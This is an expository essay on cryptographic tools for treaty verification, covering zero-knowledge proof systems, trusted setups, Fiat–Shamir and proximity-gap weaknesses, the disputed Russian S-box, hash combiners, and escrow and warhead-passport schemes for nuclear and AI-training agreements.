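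Each round halves the number of secrets and adds two group elements to the proof. A proof about a million multiplications therefore takes 20 rounds and is about 1.7 kilobytes long, including some fixed overhead. The verifier also has to merge all the bases, so checking takes longer as the computation grows. Someone with a large quantum computer could find the exponents that relate the bases and then forge proofs.

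The table compares the two transparent systems with the two that need τ. The first three proof sizes assume 32-byte elements. The STARK sizes are the range that a16z crypto gives for post-quantum systems, other than its own, that prove whole programs were run correctly. a16z is an investor promoting its own alternative, which it puts at under 100 kilobytes, so it has a reason to stress how large the other systems' proofs are.

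| | Groth16 | PLONK with KZG | Bulletproofs | STARKs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Secret, new for each statement | Secret, one for all statements up to a maximum size | Public | Public |
| Main assumptions | Attackers use only general curve operations | Diffie–Hellman problems are hard; hash behaves randomly | Discrete logarithms are hard; hash behaves randomly | Hash has no findable collisions and behaves randomly |
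| Proof size | 128 bytes | About 500 bytes | About 1.7 KB for a million multiplications | Over 200 KB to 600 KB or more |
| Main proving work | Curve operations for every multiplication | More curve operations than Groth16 | Curve operations for every multiplication, repeated as the proof folds | Hashing and arithmetic on small numbers |
| Resists quantum computers | No | No | No | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

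The assumptions for PLONK come from *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025), which supplied a step that earlier security proofs of such systems had left out. PLONK had already been in use for years.

### What the published AI proofs use

Several of the best-known proof systems for AI use elliptic curves. zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT, which prove fine-tuning steps and test scores, depend on discrete logarithms, as Bulletproofs do. ZKML (which proves the outputs of models such as GPT-2), the audit system ZKAUDIT and the open-source library ezkl all run on halo2, software written by Zcash's developers. Some versions of halo2 use KZG commitments, which need a trusted setup, and others use commitments like those in Bulletproofs, which do not. A treaty that specified halo2 but not the commitment scheme would leave open whether somebody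 might hold τ. Kaizen's proofs of training use sumcheck, which works with either kind of commitment.

Hash-based systems have so far been used mostly to prove that a finished model gave a certain answer. Balan and colleagues report a benchmark by the company Modulus Labs, which compared six proof systems on simple neural networks. For a network with 15 million parameters, the hash-based Plonky2 took about 50 seconds to make a proof, while halo2 took about 275. Plonky2 used more memory than halo2, 42 gigabytes against 19 for a network with 11 million parameters, though the gap narrowed for larger networks.

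Newer hash-based systems suit AI chips better because they calculate with smaller numbers. StarkWare's S-two works modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1, so its numbers have 31 bits instead of about 256 (Carmon, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, *S-two Whitepaper*). *Circle STARKs* (Haböck, Levit and Papini, 2024) provides the mathematics that makes this prime usable.

### Constants that anyone can recompute

Transparent systems still have constants. Bulletproofs need a curve, and STARKs need a prime and the constants inside the hash function. A designer can publish a recipe for choosing these constants, such as "hash the digits of π and take the first curve that passes the security tests", and anyone can rerun it. But the designer may have tried many recipes and published the one that gave the constants they wanted.

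Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and several colleagues measured this freedom in *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2015). They considered a designer who knows a weakness that affects a small share of curves and wants a standard to adopt a weak one. The designer can make choices such as a famous constant, a hash function, a way of turning digits into bits, and an order for the coefficients. None of these choices looks suspicious, but six choices with ten options each give a million curves. The team found that criteria like those behind Brainpool, a German family of curves, would let a designer find a curve with a weakness that only one in a million has. As a demonstration, they produced official-looking curves with the hexadecimal digits BADA55 in a coefficient.

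The NIST curves gave their designer far more freedom. Each comes with a 160-bit seed, and anyone can hash the seed to confirm the curve's coefficient. But nobody has published a checkable account of where the seeds came from. If the NSA had known of a weakness in one curve in a billion, it could have tried a billion seeds to find a weak curve. By one account, an NSA mathematician made the seeds by hashing English sentences and later forgot the wording. In 2023 Filippo Valsorda offered a reward of about $12,000 for the sentences. Recovering them would make it less plausible that the NSA chose weak curves deliberately, though a designer could also have tried many sentences to find one that produced a weak curve.

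Steering of this kind needs a weakness that is both secret and fairly common. It does not work for planting a trapdoor in the bases of a Pedersen commitment, because a designer who hashes a million strings gets a million bases with unknown exponents, and the chance that any of them matches an exponent the designer knows is negligible.

Two states can remove most of the remaining freedom. They first agree on every detail of the recipe except the seed. Each then commits to a random string. Once both have committed, they open their commitments and hash the two strings together to produce the seed. A state that dislikes the result can only refuse to open its commitment, and the other state will notice.

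### When a hash function picks the challenges

In the examples above, the verifier sends random numbers as challenges. The *Fiat–Shamir transformation* is the usual way to replace that verifier with a hash function. The prover hashes the statement and all its own earlier messages, and uses the result as the next challenge. If the hash behaves like a random function, the prover cannot know a challenge before fixing the messages that are hashed to produce it.

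A cheating prover can, however, try again in private. An impostor in the coin game from the first section survives twenty live tosses about once in a million attempts. If a hash determines the tosses, the impostor can vary its first messages a million times on a laptop and submit only the version that works. Designers of such proofs therefore usually aim for 128 bits of security.

Programmers also make mistakes about what to hash. In September 2023 an audit of a PLONK verifier for Linea, an Ethereum network, found that the software computed its last challenge from a hash that left out part of the proof. A cheating prover could learn the challenge and then adjust the missing part. The developers fixed the fault the next month.

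A proof system can be insecure even when its software is correct. Cryptographers had long known of protocols, deliberately designed to fail, that are secure with an ideal random function but insecure with every real hash function. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found the same failure in a type of proof system used in practice. These systems are based on a 2008 protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for proving that a public program gives a certain output.

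Their attack works because a program can compute the same hash as the verifier. In a simplified version, a program has two outputs, which the verifier treats as the values of a straight line at 0 and 1. The verifier compares the claimed line with the true one at a random point r. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so a false claim almost always fails. Now suppose the prover wrote the program and wants to claim that both outputs are 0. The prover includes a routine that computes r as the verifier will, by hashing the program's own description and the false claim. The program then outputs −r and 1 − r. If r = 9 and the arithmetic is modulo 23, the outputs are 14 and 15. The true line is then X + 14, which is 0 at X = 9. The claimed line is 0 everywhere, so the two lines agree at the only point the verifier checks, and it accepts the false claim.

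Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found the result exciting as theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because it worked only in highly contrived situations. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, has since extended the attack to systems in which software converts a program into the statement to be proved. Variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable, though the attacker still has to control the program.

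That condition could plausibly arise in a treaty. Negotiators would write the rule for counting operations, but each state designs its own models. Balan and colleagues point out that proofs of training generally cannot hide a model's architecture, because the architecture is part of the program being proved. The prover therefore writes some of the program. Fenzi proved that deriving the first challenge from a hash of the complete generated statement stops his attacks. This repair restores whatever soundness the system had for statements that no program generated. The treaty could also restrict models to an agreed list of building blocks.

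### The conjectures that failed in 2025

Hash-based proofs had a different problem, in FRI's assumption that values far from every polynomial of the allowed size stay far after a random fold. Suppose a prover commits to four million values that should come from a polynomial with one million coefficients. Some polynomial of that size passes through any million of the values, so even random values agree with one at a quarter of the points. Mathematicians had proved that folding works as intended if no such polynomial agrees with the values at much more than half of the points. This limit is called the *Johnson bound*, and it is one half here because that is the square root of a quarter.

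Many designers assumed that the folding also works when the values agree with a polynomial at only slightly more than a quarter of the points. This assumption, known as the *proximity gaps conjecture*, made proofs much shorter because they needed fewer random openings. If the bad values agree with a polynomial at half of the points, each opening misses the fraud with probability 1/2, so 128 bits of security take 128 openings. With agreement at a quarter of the points, that probability falls to 1/4 and 64 openings are enough.

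In November 2025, three papers refuted the conjecture within about a week. *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) gave counterexamples, though only in families of codes whose redundancy grows without limit. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the versions behind FRI and three of its successors, and proposed weaker versions. Four of the five people who had made the conjecture co-wrote the third paper, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025).

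A false conjecture does not by itself let anyone forge a proof, but Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, came closer to a forgery the following month. If many polynomials each agree with the committed values at a fair number of points, a cheating prover has many chances to find one that fits its false claim. Fenzi and Sanso turned this into an attack that affects settings used in practice by systems that calculate with small numbers for speed. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, then gave a simple counterexample for the kind of prime-based codes that many systems use, though it applies only very close to the theoretical limit.

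Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that a system advertised with 100 bits of security might really have 80, which would make a forgery about a million times easier. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that repairing this by moving to the nearest settings that nobody had refuted would make proofs 2 to 3 per cent larger. Moving to settings with a full mathematical proof of security would roughly double proof size and checking time but hardly affect the prover.

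The Ethereum Foundation chose the second course. It released a tool that calculates each system's provable security and set targets for the teams building provers for its network: 100 bits of provable security with proofs of at most 600 kibibytes by the end of May 2026, and 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 kibibytes by the end of the year. It also offered a prize for settling what remained of the conjecture. The foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 deployed systems still had their full 128 bits only if the unproved assumptions held.

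The answer came a few weeks later, with help from AI. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that over prime fields, the number of polynomials near any set of values stays manageable at any fixed distance from the theoretical limit. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) used that paper's method to prove a weaker form of the proximity gaps conjecture.

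This result does not bring back the old settings. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) explains that it needs a field much larger than some power of the number of points, and that the power depends on how close to the limit the designer wants to go. If the power were 10, a proof with a million points would need numbers of well over 200 bits for the theorem to guarantee anything.

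Designers may gain more from better methods inside the proven range. A verifier usually tests two lists of values, f and g, by testing f + αg for a random α. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) replaces α with α + βx, where β is a second random number and x is the position in the list. For about a million points and 128-bit numbers, this lowers the chance that bad values pass this step from 2⁻¹⁰⁸ to about 2⁻¹²². In a small test protocol, the change cut the prover's main message from 80 to 68 kibibytes.

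Two governments verifying a treaty should use only proven settings and treat any conjecture as unnecessary risk, because they could easily exchange proofs of several megabytes. Proof size matters much more for a blockchain, which has to send every proof across a network within seconds.

### A live exchange between two states

Governments can also have the verifier pick the challenges itself, which isn't an option for a blockchain with thousands of anonymous users. Suppose China is proving to the United States that a training run stayed under the limit. China sends its commitments, the United States replies with random numbers, and they repeat this for about twenty folds. The messages can travel by diplomatic channels over several weeks if the prover needs the time.

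This removes the Fiat–Shamir transformation and every attack on it. No program can compute in advance a number that an American official has not yet drawn. A cheat also can't retry in private. He gets one attempt per session, and each failure is visible, so a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, about one in a trillion, might satisfy both governments. If each opening adds one bit of security, 40 openings would then be enough, instead of 128. The hash function must stay at full strength, because the Chinese could search for collisions before the session began. A state might also break off whenever it received an unlucky challenge and blame the equipment, so the treaty should limit how often a session may restart.

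In some designs, the two states do not need to share parameters either. With Pedersen commitments, each state can choose the bases for the other's proofs, just as each could choose τ. This is safe for the prover because knowing the exponent that relates the bases does not help a verifier learn the prover's secrets. The prover only has to check that the bases belong to the right group.

A live exchange requires more care to protect the prover's secrets. Many security proofs assume that the verifier chooses its challenges at random, but a spying verifier may not. In the STARK example, an American who asked for the value of f at 13 would learn the last entry of the table. The Chinese should refuse, because 13 is not one of the eight permitted points. A more general protection is to make the verifier commit to its challenges before the prover's first message, so that it cannot base them on what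 it receives.

The main drawback is that the record of a session would not convince outsiders. In the coin game, the prover sent 8, the coin came up tails, and the prover answered 13. Anyone can produce that record without the secret 7 by choosing tails and 13 first, then computing 5¹³ ÷ 17 modulo 23, which is 8. If the Americans showed Japan the record of a whole session, Japan could not rule out that the United States and China had arranged the challenges beforehand. Signatures would prove which messages China had sent, but not that China hadn't known the challenges in advance.

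China also can't count on the exchange staying private. The Americans could secretly produce each "random" challenge by hashing the Chinese messages. The record would then be an ordinary Fiat–Shamir proof, which they could show to anyone. Making the Americans commit to their challenges in advance prevents this as well.

Several states can share one session by generating the random challenge together. Each commits to a random number, then all reveal their numbers, and the sum becomes the challenge. Any member that drew its own number honestly can rely on the result, even if all the others collude with the prover, so 30 members would need 30 proofs per round and no setup ceremony. A state that joined later, or an outside court, would still have only the record of the session, because it took no part in generating the challenge.

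## Using both sides' algorithms together

Commitments, hash-based proofs and jointly drawn challenges all need a hash function, and two rival governments may not agree on one. The NSA, which supplied Dual EC, also designed SHA-256, the usual American choice. Russia has its own national standards, but foreign cryptographers doubt that the designers have fully explained them. A treaty can use both countries' functions at once so that each government relies on the one it trusts, but this protects only some security guarantees and puts others at risk.

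### The pattern in a Russian table

Russia standardised the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Both use the same *S-box*, or substitution table, which replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. For example, it turns 0 into 252 and 1 into 238. The rest of both algorithms is close to linear algebra, which an attacker could undo, so their security depends heavily on this table. The standards included the table but no explanation of how its designers made it.

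In *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznechik and Stribob* (2015), Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko showed how to compute the table from smaller parts. Two of them found another way in 2017. In *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019), Perrin found a third, much simpler description, which he named TKlog after TK26, the Russian committee behind the algorithms.

The pattern appears under a special arithmetic for bytes. Doubling a byte in this arithmetic means doubling it as usual and, if the result exceeds 255, XORing it with 285. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For example, doubling 156 gives 312, and 312 XOR 285 is 37.

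| Byte | S-box output | Doubled byte | S-box output | XOR of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 221 | 4 | 207 | 18 |
| 45 | 1 | 90 | 19 | 18 |
| 156 | 78 | 37 | 92 | 18 |

The group containing 2, 45 and 156 has twelve more bytes, and doubling any of them also changes the output by 18. In a random table, each further match would have about a one in 255 chance. The non-zero bytes form 17 such groups of 15. In 16 of the groups, the output is the XOR of two parts, one set by the group and the other by the byte's place within it.

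In *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin calculates that about 2⁸³ of the roughly 2¹⁶⁸⁴ possible tables have the TKlog form. The chance that a random table has this form is therefore about 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹, comparable to the chance of winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

Chance would be a likely explanation only if there were something like 2¹⁶⁰¹ different patterns as rare as this one, so the objection that anyone who looks hard enough will find some pattern in any table is not enough. The probability of getting this form by chance would also rise to no more than 2⁻¹⁵²¹ if the designers kept only tables with good cryptographic properties, which may have this form more often, even if only one table in 2⁸⁰ was good enough.

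### The dispute at ISO

The designers maintain that the pattern is a coincidence. In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) told ISO that the table came from a pseudo-random search in 2007. They said the search looked for five properties, including resistance to the two standard methods of attacking ciphers, and that "no secret structure was enforced". Both men were also editing the ISO document that was to include Kuznyechik.

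*Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records what delegates said when ISO's cryptography group met in Tel Aviv in April 2019. Denmark, Austria, Britain, the United States, France and Germany asked for an explanation or more time. The Japanese delegate recalled that the S-box section of an early draft was empty, and that the editor had blamed the conversion to PDF.

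Vasily Shishkin, answering for Russia, said the designers had not known of the structure and would have changed the table if they had. He said it would be "dumb" to weaken an algorithm that protects Russia's own classified information. Tanja Lange replied that the United States had recommended Dual EC for government use. Her example answers his objection, because a trapdoor that only its maker can use does not expose the maker's own information.

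The Russians had a stronger argument about consistency, and Grigory Marshalko asked when the rules had changed. ISO still listed SHA-1, an older American hash function for which researchers had produced an actual collision, whereas nobody had broken Streebog or Kuznyechik.

The group agreed to study the question for six months. Dunkelman, who took part, writes in *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization* that the Kuznyechik project was cancelled in Paris that October. Streebog had become an ISO standard a year earlier. The Russian delegation said it had lost the program that generated the table, and in Paris the alleged designer told Perrin the same. Nobody can now rerun the search, so a dishonest designer could give the same account as an honest one.

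### Has anyone found an attack?

Nobody has published an attack that exploits the hidden structure or breaks the full Kuznyechik. Schneier (2019), in *Cryptanalyzing a Pair of Russian Encryption Algorithms*, called the S-box "almost certainly an intentional backdoor". Perrin says he does not know whether it is one, but he advises against using or standardising the algorithms until the designers explain how they made them.

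Perrin's concern comes partly from Arnaud Bannier, who proved in his thesis that one kind of backdoored cipher needs an S-box that maps XOR-shifted sets of inputs to XOR-shifted sets of outputs. The Russian table has such sets among its outputs, but the matching input sets are formed by multiplication. Streebog also mixes bytes with a matrix that interacts with both kinds of set in a way Perrin does not fully understand. The designers had published this matrix as 64 rows of 64 bits, which concealed a much simpler 8 × 8 form.

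Later papers give evidence both for and against Kuznyechik's security. Fomin (2023), in *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik*, proved that the S-box's properties give no set of values that the cipher's rounds leave unchanged, which rules out one type of attack. Stănică, Dutta and Mandal (2025), in *Extended c-differential distinguishers of full 9 and reduced-round Kuznyechik cipher*, compared inputs related by multiplication and found a slight statistical bias after all nine rounds, but only in a variant that omits the first key addition. The bias does not reveal the key. Kumar, Dutta and Mandal (2026), in *Integral Distinguishers and a 4-Round Key-Recovery Attack on Kuznyechik*, recovered this variant's key, but for only four rounds.

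Streebog has a known theoretical weakness unrelated to the S-box. *The Usage of Counter Revisited* (Jean, Guo and colleagues, 2014) shows how to find a second message with the same hash faster than should be possible, by exploiting the way Streebog counts message blocks. The Russian standards look usable, but their design remains unexplained, and a government that distrusts them has no proof that they are backdoored or that they are not.

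### Hashing everything twice

A *combiner* joins two algorithms so that a given property holds if either algorithm is sound. The simplest combiner for hash functions is *concatenation*, which hashes the same data with both functions and writes the results side by side.

As a small example, suppose the American hash is the remainder after division by 7 and the Russian hash is the remainder after division by 11. A cheating state can easily find numbers with the same American hash, such as 3, 10, 17 and 24, which all leave a remainder of 3. But their Russian hashes are 3, 10, 6 and 2, so the combined values all differ. To cheat, the state needs two entries that collide in both functions. A commitment made this way stays binding as long as either function resists collisions.

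Finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts in a good 256-bit hash and about 2²⁵⁶ in a good 512-bit hash. Joux proved in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* (2004) that using two 256-bit hashes side by side does not give the strength of one 512-bit hash. The toy functions show why. The state lists the twelve numbers from 3 to 80 that leave 3 when divided by 7. Division by 11 has only eleven possible remainders, so at least two of the twelve must share one. Here 3 and 80 both leave 3, so they collide under both functions.

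Real functions such as SHA-256 let an attacker build long lists of this kind with surprisingly little work. They process a message block by block and carry a 256-bit state from one block to the next. The attacker first finds two opening blocks that lead to the same state, which takes about 2¹²⁸ work. From that state, the attacker finds two second blocks that again lead to a common state. Either opening block can precede either second block, which gives four messages with the same hash. After 128 steps, the attacker has 2¹²⁸ messages with the same hash, for about 2¹³⁵ work in total. Two of these will probably also collide in the second function.

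Concatenation therefore protects against the failure of one function but adds little strength while both are sound. It may still help if both are weak. Hoch and Shamir (2008), in *On the Strength of the Concatenated Hash Combiner*, studied an idealised case in which the attacker can easily find collisions in the basic step of each function. Even then, finding a collision in the concatenated hash takes about as much work as finding one in a single good function.

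### What the second hash can leak

Concatenation has the opposite effect on secrecy. A Russian warhead declaration would pass through SHA-256 as well as Streebog, and the Americans would see both results. If the NSA could recover the input from a SHA-256 hash, Streebog could not protect the declaration.

Splitting the data between the two schemes instead keeps it secret if either scheme is hiding, but prevents cheating only if both are binding. Suppose a site has 42 warheads and the count can be anything from 0 to 500. The state picks a random number, 300, and calculates a second, 243, so that the two add up to 42 modulo 501. It commits to 300 with one scheme and to 243 with the other. A spy who breaks one commitment sees a random number and learns nothing about the count. But a state that can break the binding of the second scheme can open that commitment as 231 instead of 243, which changes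 the total to 30.

Some constructions keep several security properties at once. *Robust Multi-Property Combiners for Hash Functions* (Fischlin, Lehmann and Pietrzak, 2016) describes one that concatenates the two functions' hashes, then scrambles the result with reversible steps built from the XOR of the two functions. Reversible steps cannot create new collisions, and the XOR looks random if either function does. Each function needs its own secret random number; otherwise, a function designed to imitate the other could cancel it out.

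In another possible solution, based on a commitment scheme that Shai Halevi and Silvio Micali published in 1996, secrecy depends on neither hash. The state draws a random number of, say, 2,000 bits and publishes both of its 256-bit hashes. It then uses a randomly chosen public formula to compress the number into a short mask, adds the mask to the warhead count and publishes the sum. The two hashes total 512 bits, so even if their designers built them to leak, nearly 1,500 bits of the number remain unknown, which is enough to keep the mask unpredictable. To change the count, the state would have to find another number with the same two hashes.

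| Commitment | Binding needs | Hiding needs |
|---|---|---|
| Both hashes of the same data | One good hash | Both good |
| Data split between two schemes | Both good | One good scheme |
| Both hashes of a long random number, which masks the data | One good hash | Neither |

The last method best suits two governments that distrust each other, because each needs to trust only its own hash function when it checks the other's commitments. The method makes zero-knowledge proofs about the committed data slower, since the prover must show that it hashed the longer number correctly.

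### Two proofs of one statement

The two sides can also combine proof systems. If the United States fears that Russia knows a flaw in one system, it can ask Russia for proofs of the same statement in two unrelated systems and accept the statement only if both proofs pass. Russia can then prove a false statement only if it can forge proofs in both systems.

Both proofs must refer to the same commitment. Otherwise Russia could present one set of training records to the first system and a different set to the second. Each side's programmers should also independently translate the treaty's rules for one of the systems. If both systems used a shared translation, a missing condition like the one that left Zcash open to counterfeiting until June 2026 would weaken both proofs in the same way.

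Secrecy again requires both systems to be good, because the Americans receive both proofs and can study whichever one leaks. The second proof protects the verifier but adds risk for the prover. A treaty could therefore let the verifier nominate a system whose soundness it trusts, and let the prover reject any system whose secrecy it doubts. The prover can demand secrecy that holds even against unlimited computing power, as Groth16's does once its parameters have passed the full check.

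### A sealed map of North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed a way out of a deadlock over North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites at the start of negotiations, but for North Korea this would mean having handed over a list of targets if the talks failed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already suggested using sealed declarations to check limits on warheads without tagging the warheads.

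The scheme lays a grid over the country with lines one minute of latitude or longitude apart, about 1.15 miles from north to south and 0.89 miles from east to west. This gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each point's two coordinates, written in binary and joined, form an 18-bit key, so the point at (420, 360) has the key 110100100101101000. The key gives the point's position in a Merkle tree, with each bit determining whether to take the left or right branch. Every point, even an empty one, gets a commitment, so the tree does not reveal which points hold the expected 100 to 200 sites. North Korean diplomats could bring the top hash to the first meeting on a slip of paper.

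Each site's entry has two layers. The inner layer lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. The outer layer gives the site's type, coordinates and status, and contains a hash of the inner layer. It also includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that the commitment was made after the number was issued. North Korea could open the outer layer early and the inner one just before an inspection.

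If American intelligence suspected a hidden site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would show whether the declaration included that point. Inspectors would visit a declared site in its turn, while an undeclared one would trigger a special inspection. This gives North Korea a strong reason to declare everything at the outset. But each positive answer confirms a target, and with enough questions the United States could locate every declared site, so a treaty would have to limit the number of questions.

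Philippe and colleagues suggest having each side propose a hash function it trusts and using a multi-property combiner to join the two. If doubts arose later, North Korea could commit again with a new combination.

### A passport for each warhead

The escrow seals one declaration, whereas the scheme in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) tracks every warhead from production to dismantlement. Each warhead has a "warhead passport", which gains an entry whenever somebody moves, repairs or otherwise handles the warhead. The entry records the time, place, status, operation, components and people involved, plus the hash of the previous entry. The owner commits to each field separately, joins the commitments in a Merkle tree and sends the other country the root hash with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the rules.

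Retired American officials who had worked with both countries' inventory systems helped to write the rules. These are some of them:

- Each entry must be later than the one before (the Russian version also allows the same time).
- A journey must take a plausible time. An American warhead going to a missile at Minot or Malmstrom, for instance, may take between 1 and 360 minutes.
- When an American warhead changes hands, the entry must name two different people.
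- An American warhead must have its tritium bottle and battery unless its status is inactive.
- After a Russian rail crew takes over a warhead, the next entry must be a rail shipment.
- Russian depot-level maintenance may take place only at a central storage site.

If a blizzard delays a Russian train beyond the permitted time, Russia cannot prove that the entry follows the rules, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals the explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

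The entries do not show which warhead they belong to. At agreed intervals, each country may ask the other to open particular fields. Suppose Russia learns that one entry records maintenance at Pantex, the American assembly plant in Texas, and also learns which entry came before it. Since the warhead was not transported between the two entries, Russia can infer that it was already at Pantex. Repeated openings give each side a partial history of the other's arsenal. But the published rules cover individual warheads and set no limit on their total number. A warhead that never received a passport would also not appear in the entries.

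Perry and Zhukov built a working prototype. Each proof covers about 23 million constraints (the basic equations the proof system checks). On a rented server with 64 gigabytes of memory, preparing the data took an average of 4 minutes 25 seconds and making the proof almost 33 minutes. Checking the proof took about 23 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day, the figure they use to estimate storage, preparing the data and making the proofs would keep about 260 such servers busy around the clock, which a government could afford. The hashes and opened fields would take only 22.3 gigabytes over 30 years.

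They suggest deleting proofs after checking them because the owner could make them again. Keeping the proofs would be better, since a state in a dispute might refuse to recreate them, and storing all the 384-byte proofs would take only about another 42 gigabytes.

### Which hashes and which setup

The prototype concatenates SHA-256 with GOST R 34.11-94, a Russian hash function from 1994. *Cryptanalysis of the GOST Hash Function*, published in 2008, showed how to find collisions in the Russian function in about 2¹⁰⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, and an input that produces a given hash in about 2¹⁹² instead of 2²⁵⁶. The collision attack is still far beyond any computer, but it takes about eight million times less work than the design was meant to require. Russia bears the risk because, if it distrusts SHA-256, it has only the weakened function to assure it that the Americans cannot alter their entries.

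Russia has replaced that function with Streebog, partly because of its theoretical weaknesses, according to Jean's slides. Perry and Zhukov chose the older function because they could test their program against existing ones, and they say that others can easily swap in Streebog. Doing so would bring in the disputed S-box, but for binding, that should worry the Americans little, since they could rely on SHA-256.

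Perry and Zhukov also write that a weakness in one function does not affect overall security, which is true for collisions but not for secrecy. The design publishes both hashes of every field, with a random number added, so a function that leaked its input would expose the field. The commitment with a long random number would remove this danger.

Using both national standards takes a lot of computation. According to Perry and Zhukov, proving that one entry belongs to a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 and 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Poseidon would save most of the 33 minutes, but both governments would have to trust a younger function that neither had chosen as its standard.

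The dual hash also does not protect the proofs' own parameters. The prototype uses Groth16, which needs a trusted setup. Perry and Zhukov list these parameters among the things to agree on in advance but describe no ceremony for generating them. A state that knew the secret numbers from the setup could attach a valid proof to an entry that broke the rules. The other side might still catch the violation by opening the right fields, because forging the proof does not change the commitment.

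Two states don't need a trusted setup ceremony, since each can generate the parameters for the other's proofs. The American and Russian rules differ, so the prototype needs two sets of parameters anyway.

### Choosing inspection sites at random

Choosing at random which sites inspectors visit or which entries to open prevents either side from steering the selection. An inspected state that makes the choice can avoid its false entries, while inspectors who make it can concentrate on whatever interests their military planners. If a declaration lists 150 sites and 10 of the entries are false, inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have a 77 per cent chance of reaching at least one false entry.

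The two states can draw the number themselves, just as treaty members can generate a joint challenge. North Korea commits to 118 and the United States to 97. They then open the commitments and add the numbers to get 215. Subtracting 150 leaves 65, so the inspectors go to site 65.

The state that opens second learns the result before the other does. If site 65 would embarrass North Korea, North Korea could claim a technical fault and ask for a new draw. If a state fails to open its commitment, the treaty should therefore let the other side choose the site.

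A public source of random numbers makes the exchange unnecessary and lets outsiders check the draw. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Patton and Podvig designed such a draw for a state acting alone. The state has 300 missile silos and promises to keep at least 200 empty. It publishes a numbered list of 200 hashes, each computed from the name of an empty silo and a random number. Every six months, it must open one of these silos for commercial satellites to see.

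The random number comes from a public beacon, as in some of the setup ceremonies, but this one publishes a new number at fixed intervals. Patton and Podvig favour a beacon at the University of Chile, which takes its randomness from sources such as earthquake signals and Santiago's public transport. Other candidates include American and Brazilian beacons, a network called drand that no single operator controls, and the EuroMillions lottery. In their example, the Chilean number published at 19:30 UTC on 17 June 2025 selects lines 142 and 138. The state reveals both entries, and anyone can hash them to check that they match the list. The last bit of the beacon's number then selects line 138, Silo D-96, for the next day's demonstration.

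Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles instead of 100, so that only 150 silos are empty. If it fills the other 50 of the list's 200 entries with loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25 per cent chance of exposing one, and four demonstrations have a 68 per cent chance. The state could instead list 50 of its empty silos twice. The draw picks two lines to guard against this, but Patton and Podvig acknowledge that it would rarely find a duplicate. The chance is about one in 400 per draw, and observers could not compare draws if the state issued a fresh list each time. A zero-knowledge proof that all 200 entries name different silos would rule out duplicates. North Korea's map would not need such a proof, because each point has only one place in the tree.

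The worked example also protects each silo's name with a random number of only ten digits. Trying every number with all 300 names takes three trillion hashes, which a good graphics processor can compute in minutes. A real list would need random numbers of at least 128 bits, or about 39 digits. It should also print the hashes in full, whereas the example cuts them to eight characters.

The operator of a beacon could rig the draw or tell someone the number early. A treaty could reduce this risk by adding numbers from Chile's beacon, drand and a lottery. The sum is unpredictable if at least one source is honest, provided that no other operator can see the honest number before publishing its own.

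## Attacks that only one side knows

*Secret cryptanalysis* is an attack that one party knows and has not published. Unlike a trapdoor, it exploits a weakness that nobody planted. Even if two states run a flawless ceremony, or use a transparent setup with no secret, one of them may therefore still be able to break the resulting system.

A state with a secret method for computing discrete logarithms could recover trapdoors even after honest participants had destroyed them. The three-state ceremony described earlier published the values 2, 9 and 8. A state with this method could work out which power of 2 gives 9, learn that τ is 5 and forge proofs. It could also find the exponent that relates two Pedersen bases, even if both sides drew the bases by public lottery. Inspectors who reviewed the ceremony, the software and the equipment would find nothing wrong.

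### Leads that became public

The best-documented case concerns *differential cryptanalysis*, which compares how a cipher encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way. A toy cipher takes a number from 0 to 7, XORs it with a secret key, looks up the result in a public table and XORs the table entry with a second key.

| Table input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
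| Table output | 6 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

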